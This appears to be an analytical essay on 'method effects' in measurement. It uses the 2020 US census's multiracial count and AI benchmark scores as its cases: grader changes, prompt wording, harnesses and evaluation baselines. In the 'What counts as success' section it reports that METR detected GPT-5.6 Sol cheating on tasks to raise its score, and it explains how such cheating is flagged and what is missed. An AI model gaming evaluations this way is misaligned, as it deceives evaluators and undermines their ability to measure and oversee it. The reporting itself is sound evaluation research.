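The National Academies had been more cautious in 2023, before any of these three papers appeared. Their panel judged that the new format and processing had "played a major role" but that the size of the effect was "not knowable", because the bureau had neither classified the same people by both methods nor traced individuals from one census to the next. Anders and colleagues have since done something close to that tracing. The panel recommended that the bureau classify a sample of 2020 respondents by both methods, ask people what they meant by the origins they wrote, and publish a bridge between the two censuses. The bureau had published a table matching the old codes to the new ones, but no counts.

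### The bureau's own population estimates

Between censuses, the bureau estimates the population each year by starting with the last census, adding births and migration, and subtracting deaths. Its 2020 estimates used race data carried forward from 2010. The multiracial share was 2.9% in those estimates and 10.2% in the 2020 census.

The 2010 census also found 2.9%, but that figure is not directly comparable with the estimate for 2020 because it includes people who are White and Some Other Race. The estimates have no Some Other Race category and treat these people as White. The matching percentages therefore do not show that the share stayed the same.

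The National Academies' report includes a rough like-for-like comparison. Removing Some Other Race from the 2020 census in the same way lowers the multiracial share from 10.2% to 4.0%, so combinations with Some Other Race account for 6.2 points of the 7.3-point gap between the census and the estimates.

The remaining 1.1 points are about 3.6 million people. They could be people who changed how they identify, a change the estimates would miss because they carry forward the answers from 2010. They could also be people whose written origin gave them a second federal race, such as those who ticked White and wrote the name of a tribe. The number of non-Hispanics counted as White and American Indian grew by 2.3 million, so this group could be a large part of the difference.

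### Ancestry as a substitute for the missing answers

Starr and Pao, like Ventura and Flores, rely on ancestry answers because the bureau has not released the write-in responses to the race question. Ancestry is an imperfect substitute because the public ACS data contain at most two ancestries per person, while the new race coding takes up to six origins from a single line. People may also write different things for the ancestry and race questions.

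Starr and Pao's figures for Native Americans are hard to interpret. The largest increase in people counted as White and Native was among those who listed no Native ancestry. Perhaps they wrote a tribe third or fourth under White on the race question, after their main European origins, and there was no room for it among their two recorded ancestries. That would support the argument that the bureau turned distant ancestry into race. But the public data do not confirm that they wrote a tribe there, and some may have ticked the American Indian box.

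Ventura and Flores's rule can err in the other direction. It keeps a Hispanic person as multiracial if the person lists two non-Hispanic ancestries, even if both belong to White, as Irish and German do. They also corrected an error in the 2020 survey, in which the bureau had classified many Brazilians as Hispanic. This correction moved about 419,000 people out of the Hispanic group.

These problems make the exact size of the method effect uncertain. They do not affect the jump between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, the flat trend in the CPS, or the linked records, because none of those results depends on ancestry.

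### The bureau's defence

The bureau replied to Starr and Pao in a January 2025 statement to the Associated Press, which Newsday carried. It said millions more people had given multiple responses to the race question in 2020 than in 2010, and that the results reflected the complex ways people identify. It also rejected calls to reprocess the 2020 answers under the 2010 rules. The 2020 form had more write-in areas and collected more responses, so the bureau thought such a comparison would be inaccurate.

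The first point does not settle the question. If "multiple responses" includes a ticked box combined with a written origin, the new form would have produced millions of them even if nobody's identity had changed.

The second point is partly right, since the 2010 rules did not cover text under the White and Black boxes. If the bureau applied the old coding to that text, it would still classify "Mexican" as Some Other Race, and much of the increase would remain. The method effect would then look small, because the count would still include the effect of the new write-in lines. If the bureau ignored the text, it would miss people who might have written the same word beside Some Other Race in 2010.

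This is a reason to publish several counts rather than none. Comparing the two versions of the rerun would show how much the count depends on the new lines, and the bureau could also report how many people ticked two or more boxes. Starr replied that the bureau could release the data and let researchers judge. He added that the bureau had not answered the objection that an origin is not the same as a racial identity. Andrew Beveridge, a sociologist at Queens College, criticised the bureau for calling the method an improvement while declining to show how much of the change the method had caused.

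Researchers were asking for a rerun before the two papers appeared. The historian Margo Anderson, who served on the National Academies panel, told Schneider (2025), in *U.S. multiracial boom was mostly an illusion*, that the requests had begun in 2021. William Frey, a demographer at the Brookings Institution, however, thought the change was not "that big of a deal" for most people who use the data.

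That may be true for someone who needs only the 2020 figures, but it is less true for anyone comparing years. Starr and Pao cite a *New York Times* article from August 2024 that presented the multiracial counts from 2000 to 2023 as one continuous series. They also warn about opinion surveys, which often weight their samples to match census totals. If a survey records race from ticked boxes alone, its multiracial group differs from the one the census counted.

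### Race questions after 2020

The next census was supposed to change the method again. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 1997 standards with new ones that combine race and Hispanic origin in a single question and add a Middle Eastern and North African category (Census Bureau, 2024).

Under that question, the multiracial count would depend heavily on whether "Hispanic" counts as one of the categories. Starr and Pao report that about 70% of Hispanics chose only "Hispanic" in the bureau's 2015 test of a combined question. If Hispanic counts, the other 30% would belong to two or more groups, close to the 32.7% in the 2020 census. If only the older race groups count, the figure would be 5.5%.

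The change has since stalled. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans for the new standards. The bureau then announced in a notice dated 11 May that the ACS would keep the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). As late as April, the bureau had confirmed its plan to introduce the combined question in the 2027 survey.

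In September 2026 the bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census altogether. Race has appeared in every census since 1790. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (Census Bureau, 2026), would restrict the form's demographic questions on the grounds that the count for dividing seats in Congress should be "colorblind". According to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026), the bureau also argues that a shorter form would encourage more people to respond.

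The ACS could still ask about race, and the bureau could take race data from government records. Contreras notes that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people. Records would also be inconsistent. In the linked data that Anders and colleagues studied, about one person in fifteen was listed under different categories in two federal sources even before the 2020 changes.

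The proposal is not final. The public had submitted 149,928 comments when the comment period closed on 2 November, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026), which opposes the changes. The bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028. Schneider (2026) points out in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* that a new administration could also revoke the rule after January 2029. If the rule takes effect, the 2030 census will have no answers on race to compare with those of 2020, and the ACS will be the main source for whether the multiracial share is still rising.

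## AI scores when the grading changes

Researchers can't recode the 2020 census because the Census Bureau has not released the write-in responses. The AI equivalent of those responses is a model's answers, which researchers usually still have or can generate again. They can run the same answers through two graders, so any difference between the two scores comes from the grading method.

### How an answer becomes a mark

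Models answer maths problems in running text, so even a benchmark with a definite answer key needs a coding rule. The grader has to find the final answer in the text, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the key.

The old grader on Hugging Face's leaderboard could fail at each of these steps. The prompt gave every model five worked examples that ended in the closing sentence where the grader looked for the answer. The grader then used algebra software to turn the text into a mathematical expression, and checked whether this equalled the expression in the key. Hugging Face lists failures such as these:

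| Step | Text | Math-Verify (new grader) | Old grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | "So it's 1/9" | 1/9 | no answer found |
| **Converting** | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | the whole equation | 0 |
| **Converting** | 100% | 1 | no answer found |
| **Comparing** | 1/3 and 0.333333 | equal | not equal |
| **Comparing** | k = 1 and 1 | equal | not equal |

If the old grader found no answer, it marked the model wrong.

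These failures differ in kind. A model that wrote "So it's 1/9" did not follow the format in the examples, which is a shortcoming but not a mathematical one. A model that wrote the equation in the closing sentence had done everything the prompt asked, so the error was entirely the grader's. Whether 0.333333 should count as 1/3 is a matter of judgement, and a strict teacher might not accept it.

### Rescoring 3,751 models

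Hugging Face began to suspect its grader because Alibaba's Qwen models scored far below Alibaba's published results. In February 2025 it switched to Math-Verify, a grader that recognises more ways of writing an answer. The switch required changing three lines of code.

The average model gained 61 problems in the rescoring, but the gains varied by topic as well as by model family. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 percentage points, followed by prealgebra at 6.93. Hugging Face thinks this is because answers in those topics are often sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. A few models gained nearly 90 points in these topics, so they must have been solving close to nine in ten of the problems while listed near the bottom of the leaderboard.

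The ranking also changed, as one would expect when a change in grading affects some models more than others. The top 20 models in mathematics were largely different afterwards. On the overall leaderboard, which combines mathematics with other tests, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

The census turns write-in responses into race categories in much the same way:

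| Step | Maths answer | Write-in response |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding the text** | The old grader looked only in the closing sentence | In 2010 the bureau captured only the first 30 characters |
| **Converting it** | Software turns the text into an expression | A master file turns each origin into a code |
| **Deciding** | The grader compares the expression with the key | The bureau counts the person's different categories |

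In both cases the new rule covered more text, which mostly raised the multiracial count and the AI scores. The bureau could not count a second race from an origin it did not code, just as the grader could not give a mark for an answer it did not find.

The effect also depended on how each model tended to write its answers, just as the census effect depended on how Cubans and Salvadorans tended to answer. DeepSeek's models gained a lot because they put their answers in typeset boxes, while a model that always used the closing sentence and gave its answers in the simplest form would have gained almost nothing.

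Hugging Face's score changes are easier to explain than the census jump because the company changed only the grader, while the Census Bureau changed both the form and the coding. Hugging Face also applied the new rule to every model already on the leaderboard, so the scores there remain comparable. But anyone who compared a DeepSeek score copied down in January 2025 with one from March would see a huge increase that came only from the new grader.

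### Two graders, identical answers

Hugging Face did not break down the 61 problems by the step at which the old grader had failed. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) provides such a breakdown for two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size). The researchers had noticed that two graders disagreed by about 20 percentage points on identical answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. To find out why, they had each model answer every problem eight times and compared three graders on the same 4,000 answers:

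| Grader | Where it looks | How it compares | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | a line starting "Answer:" | as text | 18.6% | 35.1% |
| **Intermediate** | that line or a typeset box | as text | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| **Math-Verify** | its own search, including the box | as mathematics | 96.4% | 94.5% |

The prompt included an instruction to end with a line starting "Answer:". Qwen3 had been trained to put its final answer in a box, and it often did so without adding the "Answer:" line. The strict grader therefore missed most answers. Accepting boxed answers as well raised the smaller model's score by 60 points.

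The original disagreement of about 20 points was between the intermediate grader and Math-Verify. The intermediate grader tidies the text using a fixed list of rules and then requires an exact match, so it rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2, and 2√2 when the key has √8. Math-Verify checks whether the answer and the key are mathematically equal.

Math-Verify also searches the text for answers differently, so some of those points might have come from finding more answers. Results on AIME, an American math competition, suggest that this effect was small. AIME answers are all whole numbers, which can be written in few different ways, and the two graders' scores differed there by only 1 to 3 points.

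A higher score is not always more accurate. Math-Verify accepts x² − 2x + 1 when the answer key has (x − 1)², but if a problem asks the model to factorise, the expanded form is wrong. The key can also contain mistakes, as it did in WorkBench.

Which model scored higher depended on the grader. The larger model led by 16 points under the strict grader, but the smaller model led by 6 and 2 points under the other two.

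### When the model's formatting changes

Using one grader for all models is an obvious precaution, but it doesn't always solve the problem, because training can change how a model writes. The researchers behind *Scorer Choice* had trained the Qwen3 models to reason more briefly, which shortened the smaller model's responses by 59%. Its MATH-500 results before and after this training were:

| Grader | Before | After | Change |
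|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 18.6% | 85.0% | +66 points |
| **Intermediate** | 78.2% | 85.7% | +8 points |
| **Math-Verify** | 96.4% | 93.0% | −3 points |

Each row uses the same grader at both dates, yet the results range from a very large improvement to a slight decline. The trained model used less typesetting and more often gave its answer only in the line the prompt asked for, so the strict grader could now find it. Math-Verify now missed some answers because it recognised a plain "Answer:" line only if a number or a piece of arithmetic followed, not a name or a word such as "north".

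When the researchers added a separate search for that line, the trained model's score rose by 3.2 points and the untrained model's by at most 0.7. The remaining decline was less than one point, so the training probably had little effect on the model's mathematical ability.

A similar change in formatting misled many readers in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that runs submitted code against a set of tests, and submitted each response exactly as the model wrote it. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 22% to 2%.

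The press took this as a loss of ability. Popular Science's *ChatGPT’s accuracy has gotten worse, study shows* reported that ChatGPT had become worse at generating code. But the June models had put formatting marks around their code, probably so it would display properly in a chat window, and LeetCode could not run the code with those marks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

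A revised version of the study includes that check. The researchers removed everything that was not code and submitted the rest:

| GPT-4 | As written | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2023** | 52% | 52% |
| **June 2023** | 10% | 70% |

A fall of 42 points became a rise of 18. For GPT-3.5, a fall of 20 points became a rise of 2.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou still regard the formatting as a problem, because the prompt asked for only code, and software that ran the output directly would have broken. AI as Normal Technology agrees that such changes can hurt users as much as a loss of ability would, but distinguishes what a model can do from what it does given a particular prompt. The 10% is the right figure for a developer whose software runs GPT-4's output unedited, while the 70% is closer to answering the question in the headlines, whether GPT-4 could still write code.

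In the original version of the study's mathematics test, all 500 numbers that the researchers asked GPT-4 to check were prime. The newsletter's follow-up test used 500 numbers that were not prime, and the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". This change in guessing had looked like a collapse because the original test included only primes.

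The revised study uses 500 numbers of each kind, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84% to 51%. The difference may come from the choice of numbers. The newsletter's test left out any number with a factor below 30, while the revised study includes many that are even or end in 5. The March version could recognise at least some of those.

Most of the fall is linked to the June version ignoring an instruction to work step by step. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 60% to 51%. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

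### What counts as success

Even when evaluators agree on what a model did, they still need a rule for whether it counts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means raising the score in ways the task does not allow, instead of solving the task. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR marked those runs:

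| Detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts as failure (METR's usual rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Counts as success** | over 270 hours | not given |
| **Runs dropped** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the model. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated earlier in the year, a factor of 24 corresponds to about 20 months of progress.

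The effect is so large because, if the model passes most of the long tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at even longer task lengths, where there is little or no data to locate the crossing. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Dropping the runs doesn't help much, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

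Each rule rests on an assumption about what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done if it had not cheated, and nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved the tasks. Dropping them assumes it would have done about as well as it did on other tasks of similar length.

The usual rule does not give a safe lower limit either, because it covers only the cheating that METR detects. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. Any cheating run they miss counts as a success.

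METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

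METR's usual rule of counting a run that cheats as a failure is reasonable for someone who wants work done within the rules. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model might be, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it without cheating. The combined race question raises a similar problem for the census, since the multiracial count would depend on whether "Hispanic" is treated as a category.

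The difficulty remains. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Human graders who become stricter

People's grading standards can shift without anyone deciding to change them, whereas a program applies the same rule until someone edits it. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so version changes could not cause any trend.

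For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A shift to harder questions does not seem to explain the whole rise. After adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and for the type of conversation, the researchers still found a rise of 1.57 points a month. Among easy English prompts, it was 1.30. An influx of more demanding people may have contributed, since newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month.

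The evidence is limited because the researchers had labels for the prompts but not their text, and they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Still, the rise appears in nearly every breakdown of the data, and a change in standards explains it better than the alternatives.

In 2024, the stronger of the two models kept the same share of the votes that picked a winner, while "both are bad" votes became much more common. A ranking based only on which model wins would therefore have been largely unaffected by the drift and would not have shown it.

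Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models had improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. For unchanged pairs, the share was about 18 points higher at the end than at the start. If that shift applied to all votes, the two-by-two calculation gives a method effect of +18 points and a real change of about −17. By May 2023 standards, only about 3% of votes at the end would then have been "both are bad". This estimate is rough because few pairs lasted the whole period, but it shows that a method effect can hide a trend as well as create one.

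The drift was similar across models, so it can be corrected. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Replacing one AI grader with another

Essays and research proposals have no answer key, so researchers often use AI models to grade them and tend to replace the grader when a newer version comes out. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human marks. Correlation does not reflect this difference because it stays the same if a grader takes 100 points off every essay.

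Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer graders from the same company. The average mark shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. If a school had made the switch with the largest shift between two year groups, its results would have fallen by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Adjusting the grader using essays that humans had also marked reduced this false decline to 0.1 points. Between 30 and 100 such essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can correct. The adjustment did not resolve disagreements about individual essays.

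A shift in the average is the easiest kind of change to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three AI graders score the same research proposals in machine learning, and found changes that no such adjustment could repair:

| Replacement | Average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** | higher | 37% |
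| **Gemma 3 to 4** | slightly lower, possibly by chance | 39% |
| **Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2** | higher | 59% |

If the new grader adds the same amount to every score, researchers can subtract it. If it changes the order of the proposals, they have to rescore the old ones, because two proposals that used to have the same score may now have different ones. Some of the changes in the top 30% may be noise, since an AI grader does not always give the same proposal the same score.

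The new Mistral grader was unusable for this task because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It went wrong when turning its assessment into a number, much like the old maths grader's conversion failures. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores.

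These results rule out a simple correction such as assuming that newer graders are stricter. Newer graders are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one AI grader and successive releases of another, and found a robust gain in accuracy at only one step, from the smallest size to the next.

Fully identifying a grader requires its instructions as well as its version number. To imitate an unannounced change of policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model as grader but told it to choose the lower score whenever two scores seemed to fit.

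Measuring any of these effects requires access to the old grader, which the company that runs it can withdraw. During Sunkavalli's study, a company cut off access to one of the 12 graders after it had marked all the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. Sunkavalli therefore could not measure how replacing that grader would have changed the English scores.

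## AI scores when the prompt or the surrounding software changes

A new prompt or harness changes the model's answers, whereas a new grader changes only how they are scored. The 2020 census form likewise changed people's answers by adding a write-in line under the White box. Rescoring old answers cannot measure this effect, so researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks with both the old and the new prompt or harness.

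### Why the same model answers differently

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the instructions, any worked examples and the layout. Rewording a question changes the odds of what the model writes next at every point, even if the meaning stays the same, and one difference early in a solution can lead to a different result.

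*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's model Phi-4 on different wordings of a problem about the total thickness of four books on a shelf. Phi-4 answered correctly when the request was very polite and when the story was about an artist's studio. When the problem was rewritten as a series of short questions, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

The prompt format that suits a model depends on its training. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, and Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that these models lose accuracy without it. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, can do better without it. Using one format for every model therefore favors some models over others.

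On long tasks, the harness also affects scores because it controls what the model sees at each step, including whether the model's earlier reasoning is still there. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean all the prompting, tools and attempts that draw out what a model can do.

### How much wording matters

Thakur and colleagues tested eight fairly small models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, after having one AI model reword each problem about 20 times. On average, the models solved 59% of the problems in their original wording. They solved about 13% under every valid wording (the worst-case score) and about 88% under at least one (the best-case score), an average gap of 74.7 percentage points.

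An ordinary test run could not produce either extreme, as a small invented example shows:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1** | right | right | wrong |
| **Problem 2** | right | wrong | right |
| **Problem 3** | wrong | right | right |
| **Score** | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Every run scores 67%, yet the worst case is 0% and the best case is 100%. The gap between them also grows with the number of wordings. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving any problem under any wording, independently each time. It will score about 95% on every run, but over 21 wordings its worst case is 34% and its best case is almost 100%. Phi-4's results on school mathematics are similar, at 93.4% on the original wording, 38.2% at worst and 99.2% at best.

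Rewording a whole benchmark in one particular way has a smaller effect, though it can still be large. Recasting problems in the style of a computer program turned 41.2% of the models' right answers wrong and 21.6% of their wrong answers right. With those changes, a model that started at 59% would fall by about 16 points. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of right answers wrong.

Some of these losses may come from faulty rewordings rather than from the models. An AI model, not a person, checked that each rewording kept the same answer. The paper prints an abridged version of the short questions that Phi-4 was marked wrong on, and that version contains none of the books' measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4's response was correct.

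Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this difference arises because a model that scores 94% can gain at most 6 points.

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reworded questions, typically with seven to ten wordings per question. The median model's result depended on the wording for 55% of questions on a test about common misconceptions, 37% on a test of general knowledge, and 20 to 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check of the rewordings in about 97% of cases.

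Chance explains part of this, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Faghih and colleagues therefore gave four models each wording five times. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For one Qwen model on the misconceptions test, the disagreement rate was 17.2% across different wordings and 6.6% across repeats of the same wording.

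Many such changes cancel out in the total score, but they can matter when someone chooses between models. Two versions of Meta's Llama had almost the same average score on general knowledge. The older one was 10 points more likely to be right under all five wordings tested, while the newer one was 9 points more likely to be right under at least one.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

The effects above come from changing the question, but scores can also change when only the instructions around it do. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, starting from the standard prompt of HELM, a widely used evaluation system from Stanford. With the best of the tested prompts for each model, scores rose by about 6 points on average, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

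Asking the model to reason step by step before answering raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. Automatic searches for better instructions and worked examples added only another 0.1 points.

Some of the changes in rank are too small to mean much. On one test of general reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind OpenAI's o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. The change is much clearer on a test of medical calculations, where o3 Mini led by 13 points under the standard prompt and the two were level under their best prompts.

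o3 Mini gained the least from better prompts, probably because it already reasons before it answers. This affects the trend as well as the ranking. Under the standard prompt, o3 Mini, from January 2025, scored 9.9 points more than GPT-4o, from May 2024. When both were asked to reason step by step, the difference was 7.0 points. So about 3 of the 10 points of progress were available from the older model with a different prompt.

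*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark for public administration, seems to show much smaller prompt effects. In it, 15 models summarised 850 EU legal documents under three prompts of increasing detail. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts on a 0-to-1 scale, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

The same ratio for the HELM results is about a quarter (an average gain of 6 points against a spread of 23), so the two studies are closer than they look. The ratio also depends on which models are tested. The German comparison includes models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes any prompt effect look small. Even so, individual models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, because many in the middle had nearly the same score. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the ranking as broad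 tiers.

### Training gains measured from a low starting point

If a new model is tested with a new prompt, the prompt's effect can be mistaken for the effect of training. Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for this mistake in research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for right answers. Many papers in early 2025 reported that a short period of this training had made small models much better at mathematics.

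The papers had tested their models in very different ways. Some averaged 64 answers to each problem and others used a single answer. They also used different harnesses and temperature settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words. One popular test, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on such small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs that differed only in their random numbers. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.

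They then retested the models in one harness, with the best settings for each model and ten runs on each AIME competition. These are some of the results for a small DeepSeek model and versions of it that other groups had trained further:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's original** | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| **Open-RS2** | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| **STILL-3** | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| **FastCuRL** | 36.3% | 27.0% |
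| **DeepScaleR** | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but these largely disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement from STILL-3 or the larger Light-R1. STILL-3's gain was 6 points on the 2024 competition, more than chance would usually produce between averages of ten runs, but less than 2 points on the 2025 one. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

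Some of the claimed gains were real. Reinforcement learning clearly helped base models, and training on worked solutions from larger models produced improvements that held up on the newer competition. The gains that shrank were mostly small to begin with, measured on few problems, and found in models that were already good at reasoning.

Scoring the untrained model too low exaggerates the gain from training, just as scoring the trained model too high does. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with scores published elsewhere, and found that most of the papers had understated them. Better prompts, temperatures and answer limits alone sometimes raised the untrained model's score above the trained model's.

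One of the seven papers had caused a stir by reporting that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Its starting score was about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64% for the same model. The two-by-two table has a gap:

| | Paper's settings | Better settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 49% | 64% |
| **After training with random rewards** | 70% | unknown |

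If the missing score is also 70%, training added only 6 points beyond what better settings could achieve. If it is 85%, the settings add 15 points to both models and the full gain is real. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the analysis as posted to the forum LessWrong, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. The researchers agreed that retesting everything would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not available. The reader concluded only that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims. The table supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the claims are false.

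Giving one model more attempts than the other can create the same imbalance. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticises papers that give the trained model many tries at a problem and the untrained model only one or a few. Several reported gaps between the two shrink or disappear when both get the same number of tries.

Some of the criticized researchers would agree that the ability was already there. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the seven papers, cites its own result as evidence for this, because a single example can hardly teach a model any mathematics. Researchers still disagreed in October 2026 about whether such training ever adds new abilities, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

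### The two harnesses of ARC-AGI-3

Harness effects can be far larger than a few points. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning, introduced a set of puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%.

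By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model did well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its staff traced the low score to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

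OpenAI wrote a harness that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this harness, Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair.

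In September ARC Prize began to report both kinds of score. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its "Provider Adapter" also preserves the private reasoning and summarises long histories. These are the scores on the games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Best model, March 2026** | 0.5% | no figure |
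| **GPT-5.6 Sol, July** | 7.8% | no figure |
| **GPT-6 Astra, September** | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, November** | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% required the special setup.

The rise from 0.5% in March to 100% in November reflects both new models and a new harness. With the standard harness held fixed, the rise is about 70 points, so most of it is progress in the models. The remaining 30 points are the method effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the 99.9% depended on the harness, but the headline omits that Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness.

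The adapter also does not necessarily exaggerate progress. If it had tripled Sol's score on the unpublished games, as OpenAI's similar harness did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%. Astra's lead would then be 77 points with the adapter, compared with 55 on the standard harness.

Between September and November, the standard harness score rose by almost 8 points, while the adapter scores barely moved because they were already near the maximum. The standard score also varied more with how much reasoning the testers allowed. Across those settings, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

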